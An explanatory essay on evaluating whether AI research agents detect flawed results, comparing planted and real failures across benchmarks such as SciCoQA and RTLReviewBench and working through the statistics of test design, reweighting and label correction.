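Baumgärtner and Gurevych measured 22 models' detection rates on the 92 real and 543 planted discrepancies between papers and code in SciCoQA. The two rates had a correlation of 0.94, or 0.98 without the four models in the GPT-5 family. Baumgärtner and Gurevych conclude that the planted discrepancies are reliable for ranking models but that absolute performance should be judged on the real ones. They acknowledge that the models' general capabilities may influence the correlation.

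That influence matters because the 22 models' detection rates on real discrepancies range from 3.3% to 46.7%, and almost any sensible test would separate the two ends of that range. Among the eight best models, the correlation falls to about 0.47. GPT-5 ranked first on the planted items but tied for fourth on the real ones, and GPT-5 Codex ranked fourth on the planted items but last of the eight on the real ones.

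The GPT-5 family causes most of this disagreement. When it is left out of the eight best models, the correlation among the remaining five is about 0.86, although five models are too few to establish much. The ranking on the real items is also uncertain, since the top two models each found 43 of the 92 and GPT-5 found 38, a gap of only five items.

The planted items in SciCoQA can therefore distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but they are much less reliable for choosing between two leading models, which is the choice most people running such a test have to make.

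### The level of the scores in SciCoQA

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini tied for the best detection rate on real discrepancies, at 46.7%. GPT-5 had the best rate on planted ones, at 70.0%. The gap between a model's real and planted rates varies a great deal across models.

| Model | Real | Planted, computer science only | Planted, all fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 65.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 58.7% | 64.3% |
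| GPT-5 Codex | 27.2% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% | 43.0% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.4% | 41.6% | 47.1% |
| Average of the GPT-5 family (4 models) | 33.7% | 48.2% | 52.6% |
| Average of the other 18 models | 21.3% | 22.6% | 25.0% |

The middle column gives the fairer comparison because nearly all the real discrepancies come from computer science. Almost half of the planted ones come from other fields, where codebases are smaller (a median of 31,000 tokens, compared with 53,000 in computer science) and models find more of the discrepancies.

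Within computer science, the 18 models outside the GPT-5 family found planted discrepancies only slightly more often than real ones. This is a little surprising, because the planted edits add only 2.4 lines and remove 3.1 on average, nearly always in a single file.

The close match may be partly luck, because some differences between the two sets make the real discrepancies harder to find and others make them easier. Paper omissions, the hardest type to find, are more common among the real discrepancies. A model can look in the code for a step that the paper describes, but when the code contains a step that the paper never mentions, the model has to judge whether the paper should have mentioned it. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 41.9% of paper omissions, 56.4% of differences and 62.7% of code omissions.

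The scoring, however, favoured the real items, because a report on a real discrepancy could match either of two descriptions in the answer key. Accepting either description instead of only one raised the models' scores by up to six percentage points.

The different mix of types explains less than one might expect. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates for each type are applied to the two mixes, the planted score comes out less than three points higher, while the actual gap is almost ten. For GPT-5 the same calculation gives about three points out of nearly 29. (The rates by type combine real and planted items, so these are rough figures.)

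Most of GPT-5's gap probably has another cause. GPT-5 planted the discrepancies, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych suggest that it may have benefited from this. A straight line fitted to the scores of the 18 models outside its family predicts that a model scoring 70.0% on planted items, as GPT-5 did, would find about 61% of the real ones, but GPT-5 found 41.3%.

GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Codex did not plant any failures, yet they also fall well below the line, by about 9 and 15 points. Related models may tend to find the same kinds of flaw. If so, leaving the planting model out of the comparison is not enough, and a builder should be wary of planted scores for every model in that model's family.

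### Real and planted bugs in the same hardware designs

In SciCoQA, the real and planted items come from different papers, so any difference between them could be partly due to the papers. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) avoids this by comparing real and planted bugs in the same designs. The designs are small pieces of register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how a digital circuit stores and processes data from one clock cycle to the next.

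Mahmud gave twelve models the specification of a circuit and one version of its code at a time, and asked them to say whether the code was correct without running anything. Each of the 42 designs had a correct version, a version with a real bug, and a version with a planted bug that changed a single operation, for example by swapping the two outcomes of a condition. Every model judged every version, which gave 504 judgements of each kind of bug.

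| | With the real bugs | With the planted bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) |
| Correct versions rejected | 22.0% | 20.6% |

The models missed real bugs about three times as often as planted ones, though the gap looks much smaller in detection rates (94.4% for real bugs and 98.2% for planted ones). Ten of the twelve models missed more real bugs than planted ones. Of the other two, GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one planted bug and no real ones. The miss rate matters more when a person checks everything the agent flags, because only the missed bugs remain, and a test with planted bugs would put their number at about a third of the true figure.

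The difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Mahmud's significance test treats all 504 judgements as independent, although one especially deceptive bug could fool several models at once. Llama 3.3 70B alone accounts for nine of the 28 misses on real bugs and four of the nine on planted ones. The difference also depends on which bugs were planted. In a slightly larger set of 50 planted bugs, swapped outcomes caused six of the ten misses, so a set with more swapped outcomes would have been harder.

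The nearly unchanged rate of false alarms is not evidence about whether planted failures are realistic, because the correct versions were identical in both conditions. The small difference presumably arose because models do not always give the same answer twice.

The shared correct versions also make overall accuracy misleading. Across the 12 models, accuracy with real bugs and accuracy with planted bugs correlate at about 0.95, but half the items in each accuracy score are the same correct versions, and most of the errors are false alarms on them. Detection rates on the planted bugs hardly distinguish the models, since 11 of the 12 missed at most one. A builder who reports a correlation should therefore calculate it from detection rates alone, using bugs hard enough that the rates differ between models.

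### Where the "real" bugs came from

Language models, not engineers, wrote the real bugs in this comparison. Mahmud took them from *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?* (Zhu and Ranawat, 2026), which collected faulty code that Qwen2.5-Coder models wrote when trying to solve published design exercises. The code compiled but failed the tests. The bugs are real in the sense that nobody planted them. They are good evidence about reviewing AI-written code, which is often what a research agent does, and weaker evidence about reviewing code written by people.

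Mahmud suggests that the planted bugs were easier because each one changes a single visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right. Mahmud also notes that the published solutions may be in the models' training data, and remembering them could have helped with the planted bugs. It would help less with a real bug, because the surrounding code also differs from the published solution.

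### Checking the oracle and the reasons

The main set in *RTLReviewBench* originally had 120 designs. Mahmud inspected supposed bugs that had failed their tests by only a small margin and found six that were not bugs. In those six, the code did the same thing as the correct version, and the tests had failed because of how the simulator handles delays and the first instant of a run.

Those six designs, 5% of the set, accounted for 59 of the 118 missed bugs. In all 59 cases, the model had correctly judged the code to be sound. Before the audit, most models also seemed to miss 30–50% of the bugs written by one particular code generator, but this apparent weakness came entirely from three of the six designs. Without the audit, Mahmud would have greatly overstated the models' weakness on real bugs. Six such designs are easy to overlook in a set of 120, so a builder who finds a gap between real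 and planted scores should check the missed real items first.

Zhu and Ranawat show that this kind of artefact can reverse the apparent effect of giving a model more information. They asked GPT-5.5 to repair 79 planted bugs, some of them in the same design, with and without the specification, and compared each repair with the correct code in a simulator. The specification appeared to reduce the success rate from 75.9% to 64.6%. When they excluded the first clock cycle from the comparison, the specification raised the rate from 91.1% to 98.7%. A formal check of whether each repaired circuit behaves identically to the correct one agreed closely with the second result.

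A model can also reject faulty code for the wrong reason, which matters here because some of the 12 models rejected about half of all correct code. Mahmud had two language models judge the explanations behind all 1,309 correct detections in the main set of 114 designs. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation labelled as a false claim. The explanation identified the real defect in 94% of cases. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty versions but correctly explained only 41%.

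In one design, the circuit reset at the wrong moment. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected the design, but they flagged a valid piece of syntax as the error and did not mention the reset.

Mahmud did not check the explanations for the planted bugs, so the comparison of 28 misses with nine uses only the verdicts. A swapped symbol may be easier to explain than a flaw spread over several lines, in which case counting only well-explained detections would widen the gap.

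### Inserted errors and a model's own errors

The comparisons so far concern errors in somebody else's work. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, studied errors in a model's own reasoning. They looked at training rather than testing, to find out whether a model that practises correcting inserted errors learns to correct its own.

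Wu and colleagues used three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and two simple tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Each model learned from worked solutions. The researchers had inserted one to four wrong steps into a fifth of these solutions, each followed by a sentence admitting the mistake and then the correct step. The model learned to produce the admission and the correction, but not the mistake.

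The inserted errors matched natural ones well. Wu and colleagues based them on mistakes that models made after training only on correct solutions, such as forgetting to carry a digit. They took 100 natural multiplication errors from each of the three models and generated 10,000 artificial errors at the same point in each solution. The artificial errors included exactly the same wrong step for 95.3% to 99.0% of the natural errors, depending on the model.

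Even so, the training carried over poorly. Wu and colleagues gave each trained model a solution that stopped just after an error and let the model continue. The error was either inserted or a natural mistake by a version of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | What the model did | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, Sudoku | Recognised the error | 94% | 8% |
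| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | Recognised the error | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, multiplication | Recognised the error | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, multiplication | Corrected the error | 99% | 40% |

The training also improved the final answers only a little. Accuracy rose by less than five percentage points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about ten points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

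One possible explanation was that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. Wu and colleagues therefore added the Sudoku task, where checking a move only requires looking at the row, column and box. The models still failed to recognise most natural errors.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to context. The artificial errors included nearly all the mistakes that models make but put them in random places, while a model makes a mistake where something in the problem leads it to that mistake. Suppose a model reliably adds 20 and 30 but tends to lose a carry in long sums. If "20 + 30 = 60" is inserted, the model's own calculation differs from the text, and the error is obvious. When the model loses a carry itself, its calculation matches the wrong result.

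Some of the failed corrections fit this explanation. In a quarter of the cases where the Qwen model failed to correct a natural multiplication error, it repeated the original error, sometimes right after saying it had made a mistake. Wu and colleagues do not establish exactly how this happens inside the model.

The study shows that a set of planted failures can contain the right mistakes, in roughly the right proportions, and still differ from real failures in a way that matters. This is only indirect evidence for test builders, because the study doesn't measure how well ordinary models find either kind of error, and its models and tasks are far simpler than those in research. The risk of such a difference is greatest in tests of whether an agent can judge its own run, because an agent that chose a weak baseline believing it was adequate will probably still believe so when it reviews its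 work.

Whether a model corrects an error may also depend on who appears to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) opens with an example in which a model objects when a user writes that 1 + 1 is 3, but not when the same statement appears in its own answer. The benchmark has separate sets of inserted errors in trivial questions, inserted errors in multi-step mathematics problems, and genuine errors from model-written solutions. The sets become more complex in that order, so a lower score on the genuine errors could be due to their complexity rather than to their being genuine.

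### False alarms on planted and real material

Planted tests can also mislead readers about how often an agent will object to sound work. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ARGUS, a system for auditing studies that estimate a policy's effect by comparing places with and without the policy over time. ARGUS rates how well a study supports each of eleven requirements, such as evidence that the places were developing similarly before the policy began.

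The planted flaws were made by taking a short invented study that reported good evidence on all 11 points and damaging one point at a time. ARGUS found eight of the 11 flaws and raised no false alarms on the undamaged study. With only 11 flaws, the 95% interval for its detection rate runs from about 43% to 90%.

ARGUS did much worse on real papers. Two people labelled the risks in five economics papers and agreed on a final set of labels. ARGUS completed 33 assessments of these papers, and in 25 of them its risk rating was higher than the agreed label. These are disagreements about severity, so not all of them are false alarms, and five papers are a small sample. But the planted test had shown no sign of this problem. The invented study stated its evidence clearly, while real papers often mention it briefly, put it in a figure or leave it out. In a larger set of 26 papers, ARGUS found no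 relevant evidence for about 40% of its assessments and gave no rating.

An earlier version of the planted test was even more misleading because it described each flaw in the exact phrases that a simple keyword search looked for, so the search found all of them. After Zhang and colleagues rewrote the flaws in natural language, the search found two of the 11.

Performance on planted and real errors can be similar when the errors are simple. In *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025), a language model generated errors in four clean data tables, and three existing detection programs searched for them. Their scores were close to those on real errors for nearly all combinations of program and table. The match was closest in both precision and recall for Raha, the most effective of the three. This agreement may not extend to failed research, because deciding whether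 a conclusion follows requires much more judgement than finding a wrong entry in a table.

### Estimating how many failures remain

Testers can also use planted faults to estimate how many real faults a reviewer missed. They plant some faults in a program, have the reviewer look for faults, and base the estimate on the share of planted ones found. The estimate's accuracy depends entirely on whether the reviewer finds the same share of real faults. People usually credit the software engineer Harlan Mills with proposing this method, known as error seeding, in the early 1970s.

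Suppose a builder plants 20 faults in a research codebase, and an agent finds 16 of them along with 8 real ones. The agent found 80% of the planted faults. If it also found 80% of the real faults, the total number of real faults is:

8 ÷ 0.80 = 10

So two real faults remain. But if real faults are only half as likely to be found as planted ones, the agent found 40% of them, and the estimate becomes:

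8 ÷ (0.80 × 0.50) = 20

Now 12 faults remain instead of two, from the same review. The general formula is:

estimated real faults = real faults found ÷ (planted detection rate × *k*)

Here *k* is the detection rate for real faults divided by the rate for planted ones. The original method assumes *k* is 1. The comparisons in SciCoQA and RTLReviewBench suggest how much *k* can vary.

| Where *k* comes from | *k* | Estimated real faults | Still to be found |
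|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed equal | 1.00 | 10 | 2 |
| Twelve models on *RTLReviewBench* | 0.96 | 10.4 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro on SciCoQA | 0.83 | 12.1 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5 on SciCoQA | 0.59 | 16.9 | 8.9 |
| Half as likely | 0.50 | 20 | 12 |

SciCoQA can also serve as a rough check of the method, because the number of real discrepancies in its answer key is known. GPT-5 found 38 of them and 70.0% of the planted ones. Error seeding would therefore estimate a total of 54, when the key contains 92. For GPT-OSS 20B, which found 39 real discrepancies and 47.1% of the planted ones, the estimate would be 83. (The method properly requires real and planted faults in the same code, which SciCoQA does not have.)

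The estimate is also uncertain because only 20 faults were planted. With 16 of them found, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 58% to 92%, so even if *k* really were 1, the estimated total could be anywhere from about 9 to 14. Planting more faults would narrow that range but would not correct a wrong value of *k*. Somebody also has to confirm that the eight other reported faults are real before using the formula. If three of them are false alarms, the estimate falls from 10 to about 6.

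The planted faults alone are not enough to measure *k*. Measuring it also takes a set of real failures from similar work whose number is already known. It has to be measured with the same agent, because the figures for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro show that a value from one model may be badly wrong for another.

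## Designing a test that uses both

Suppose a company wants a research agent to take over some existing machine-learning projects. The company first needs to know whether the agent would report it if a project's main result were invalid. The results below are invented so that readers can follow each calculation from start to finish.

### The claim and the task

The builder should write down the claim first, because it determines which items belong in the test. Here the claim is: "When asked to continue a machine-learning project whose main result is invalid, the agent tells the user so in *x*% of cases. When the result is sound, it wrongly objects in *y*% of cases."

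Every failure in the test has to overturn the main result. A bug that changes a score by half a point but not the conclusion doesn't qualify, even if it is real and somebody fixed it.

The agent also needs an ordinary job with no hint that anything is wrong. The job could be to add a second dataset and draft the results section, which gives the agent a reason to run the existing code and open the flawed file. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a small task of this kind, in which a collaborator's script supplies an outdated dataset. The only sign is that the file's hash (a fingerprint computed from its contents) doesn't match the expected one. The agent should check the hash and stop before it starts an expensive training run.

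A failure counts as detected if the agent tells the user in its final message that the main result can't be relied on. The builder separately records whether the agent opened the flawed file and whether it mentioned the flaw only in its notes.

### Choosing the numbers

The builder collects 100 projects with a real failure and a confirmed fix. The repaired version of each project is the clean twin. It also serves as the host for two planted failures, each in its own copy. This gives 400 items:

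- 100 real failures
- 200 planted failures
- 100 clean twins.

If the real and planted failures come from the same projects, a gap between the scores on the two sets can't be due to one set having larger or more obscure projects. The builder still has to check the items for contamination and artificial signatures.

The real failures limit the size of the test. AIFaultBench needed two and a half hours per bug to reproduce its failures. At that rate, reproducing 100 failures would take about 250 hours, and somebody would still have to confirm that each one overturns the main result.

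With *n* failures and a detection rate of *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

In SciCoQA, the best models found 46.7% of 92 real discrepancies, with a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points. GPT-5 found 70.0% of 543 planted ones, with a margin of about ±4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many failures. At a detection rate near 50%, a margin of ±10 points takes about 96 failures and a margin of ±5 points takes about 384.

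The narrower margin does not remove bias. Planting ten times as many discrepancies would shrink the margin to about 1 point, but the estimate would still be centred on 70%, even though GPT-5 found only 41.3% of the real discrepancies.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that this assumption can be badly wrong when several items share source material. On one reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. SciCoQA's 543 planted discrepancies come from 204 papers. If a model always found or missed all the discrepancies in a paper together, the margin of error would be roughly 6 points instead of 4. In the worked design, each project contains two planted failures, so the builder should group the failures by project when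 calculating the standard error.

For small sets, the formula can fail even when the items are independent. In simulations with 100 items, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) found that its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, which each take a few lines of code. The methods differ most when the measured rate is near 0% or 100%. If the agent raises no false alarms on 100 clean twins, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

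Suppose the agent objects to 8 of the 100 clean twins. The Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate is 4% to 15%, which is too wide if invalid projects are rare. Suppose 5% of the company's projects are invalid and the agent detects 40% of those. About a third of its objections are then justified if the false-alarm rate is 4%, but only about an eighth if it is 15%. A company that cares mostly about wasted investigations should spend more of its budget on sound projects.

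### Comparing two agents

When two agents work on the same items, the builder should compare them item by item. Suppose agent A finds 36 of the 100 real failures and agent B finds 48. If the builder treats these results as separate samples, the interval for the 12-point gap runs from about −2 to 26 points, so the gap could be due to chance. But suppose both agents found 30 of the same failures, so A alone found 6 and B alone found 18. The paired interval then runs from about 3 to 21 points, which is reasonable evidence that B is better.

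Running each item several times also helps, because an agent may find a failure in one run and miss it in the next. The builder should average the runs for each item, because counting five runs on 100 failures as 500 independent results would make the confidence interval much too narrow.

Under the assumptions of one of Miller's examples, a test with 100 items run once each has an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if the gap is at least 19 points. This minimum gap falls to about 12 points with five runs per item, and to about 8 with 200 items and five runs each. The 8-point figure is optimistic here because the planted failures come in pairs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can do such calculations before anyone builds the test.

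The 100 real failures are thus too few to separate two closely matched agents. The planted failures can separate them better, provided neither agent is related to the model that planted the failures.

### Reweighting the planted failures

Planted failures rarely have the same mix of types as real ones. Leaks are easy to plant, so suppose the builder planted one in every project and a different flaw in the second copy. Agent A's results are:

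| Type of failure | Real failures found | Planted failures found |
|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 12 of 20 (60%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Weak or broken baseline | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Error in the evaluation code | 11 of 25 (44%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Claim that the runs don't support | 5 of 15 (33%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Total | 36 of 100 (36%) | 132 of 200 (66%) |

Pooling the two columns would be a mistake. Agent A found 168 of the 300 failures, or 56%, but that figure depends on how many the builder happened to plant. With 2,000 planted failures, it would be close to 65%.

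To reweight the planted score, the builder multiplies the planted detection rate for each type by that type's share of the real failures:

(0.20 × 80%) + (0.40 × 40%) + (0.25 × 60%) + (0.15 × 50%) = 54.5%

The mix of types therefore explains 11.5 points of the 30-point gap between planted and real scores. The other 18.5 points remain.

Reweighting also makes the score less precise. Each baseline failure now counts 2.7 times as much and each leak 0.4 times as much, so the result depends heavily on 30 baseline items. The margin of error rises from 6.6 to 8.6 points, not counting uncertainty about the real mix. If the builder had planted 80 baseline failures, 50 evaluation errors, 40 leaks and 30 unsupported claims from the start, the margin would have stayed at 6.6 points.

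Statisticians call this method post-stratification. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) used it to check a study of what agents omit from their reports. The paper divided the items into 20 groups and reported the range of weights (0.88 to 2.38) and the size of the smallest group (17 items). Both figures are worth publishing because a large weight on a tiny group means a few items have a large effect on the score.

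### What reweighting can't fix

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) sets out the general conditions for reweighting. Here, they require that planted and real failures of the same type be equally easy to find, and that every type of real failure also appear among the planted ones.

The table shows that the first condition fails. Agent A found planted leaks more often than real ones, perhaps because the real leaks were spread over more files. Reweighting by type cannot remove that difference. In SciCoQA, the mix of types also left most of GPT-5's gap unexplained.

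Differences in difficulty can also change which agent ranks first. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) points out that a test with the wrong mix of easy and hard items gives the wrong weight to the gap between two models at each level of difficulty. If agent A is better at easy failures and agent B at hard ones, a test full of easy planted failures will favour A.

The builder could sort items by difficulty as well as type. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) measures difficulty as the average score of several models on each item, then reweights by difficulty. For the worked design, other models would first have to attempt all the real and planted failures. But four types at three difficulty levels make 12 groups, and some would contain only one or two real failures.

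If the real failures include a type that nobody planted, the planted detection rate for that type is unknown, and reweighting the other results can't provide it. The mix of real failures may also be wrong, because it includes only failures that somebody noticed. Matching the planted failures to that mix will reproduce the bias.

For these reasons, the estimate for the claim should be the 36% from the real failures, with a Wilson interval of 27% to 46%. The planted results are more useful for showing which types of failure the agent misses. Agent A is weakest on bad baselines in both columns, which is better evidence of that weakness than either column alone.

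### Correcting for wrong labels

Some of the 100 "real failures" may be sound. Let *q* be the share of items labelled as failures that are in fact sound, *f* the rate at which the agent objects to those items, and *r* its detection rate on genuine failures. Then:

observed rate = (1 − *q*)*r* + *qf*

Solving for the true detection rate gives:

*r* = (observed rate − *qf*) ÷ (1 − *q*)

Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the agent objects to those items 8% of the time, the same rate as for clean twins. If the observed rate is 36%, the corrected rate for real failures is (36% − 0.8%) ÷ 0.9, or 39.1%. The correction grows quickly as *q*, the share of wrong labels, rises, especially when the observed rate is high.

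| Share of wrong labels (*q*) | Real failures, observed rate 36% | Planted failures, observed rate 66% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 66.0% |
| 5% | 37.5% | 69.1% |
| 10% | 39.1% | 72.4% |
| 20% | 43.0% | 80.5% |
| 30% | 48.0% | 90.9% |

The corrected rate also depends on *f*. A sound project that somebody mistook for a failure may look suspicious, so the agent may object to it more often than to a clean twin. If *q* is 20% and *f* is 50%, the corrected rate for real failures is 32.5%, lower than the observed 36%. RTLReviewBench provides one real value for *f*, 18%. Twelve models each judged six supposed bugs that turned out to be correct code, and they objected in 13 of the 72 judgements. They rejected other correct code at a similar rate.

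The builder can estimate *q* by having experts check a random sample of labels without seeing the answer key. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, did this for 60 decisions. The experts agreed with the label in 39 of 40 cases where the evidence was invalid and in 16 of 20 where it was valid. One disagreement in 40 gives an estimated *q* of 2.5%, with an interval from about 0.4% to 13%. Across that interval, agent A's corrected rate would range from 36% to 40%, before accounting for ordinary sampling error.

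The four disagreements among the 20 valid cases are a reason to check the clean twins too. If 10% of the twins contained an unnoticed failure and the agent detected 36% of these failures, its true false-alarm rate would be 4.9% instead of 8%.

This correction is useful when experts can check only a sample. With 100 real failures, it is better to check every label and remove or repair the bad ones.

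### Checking the stated reason

An agent can object to an invalid result for a reason unrelated to the flaw, so its score can depend on whether the test checks the reason. In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) had 17 experts label violations of research integrity in 60 runs by research agents, then compared those labels with an automated detector's. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 85.2%. It fell by 12.7 points when the detector also had to name the right type of violation.

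A person can read all 36 of agent A's objections to the real failures and compare the reasons with the answer key. The 132 objections to planted failures take longer, so the builder might use an AI grader. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for the grader's mistakes:

true share = (accepted share + *s* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *t* − 1)

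Here *t* is the share of correct reasons that the grader accepts, and *s* is the share of incorrect reasons that it rejects. Suppose the grader accepts 110 of the 132 reasons, or 83%. In a sample graded by people, it accepts 95% of correct reasons but rejects only 60% of incorrect ones. The corrected share is (0.83 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ 0.55, or about 79%.

A poor grader makes the corrected figure much less certain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the variance grows with the inverse square of the correction's denominator, so a denominator of 0.55 nearly doubles the margin of error. It also warns against applying one correction to several models, because a grader may make different mistakes on each. In *DMAIC-Bench*, three AI judges agreed only moderately with the experts, so its main results come from the experts.

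### Choosing a source for each purpose

A company deciding whether to trust one agent needs the real detection rate. Other users of the same 400 items may care about something else.

| Purpose | Suitable source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Planted failures, with the leaders compared again on real ones | Large numbers separate strong agents from weak ones, but planting can favour related models |
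| Estimating a real detection rate | Real failures | More planted failures narrow the interval without removing the bias |
| Covering rare failures | Planted failures | A collector may find only one or two real examples of a type |
| Repeated testing during development | New planted failures, with the real ones held back | Developers gradually tune an agent to any set they reuse, and real failures are hard to replace |

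### What to publish with the score

Readers can't judge a detection rate without knowing how the builder made the items and scored the answers. The builder should publish at least:

- **The origin and date of each item.** For a real failure, this includes when the flaw first became public. For a planted one, it includes the host's publication date and the person or model that planted the flaw.
- **The oracle for each label**, along with the number of labels that experts checked and rejected.
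- **Results by source**, with the counts, the intervals and the number of separate projects. Any reweighted score should appear beside the original.
- **False alarms on clean twins**, including how many objections turned out to be correct.
- **The stated reasons**, including how many matched the flaw and who or what graded them.

The prompt and the rule for combining repeated runs belong there too, because either can change the score a lot. In a study of ordinary programs, Dong found that a model flagged 10.7% of the faulty ones in a single reading. When a program counted as flagged if any of eight readings flagged it, the model caught 30.0% of the faulty programs but also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. In a related experiment on 56 faulty programs, adding one sentence to the prompt, an instruction to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, raised the number flagged from 10 to 25.
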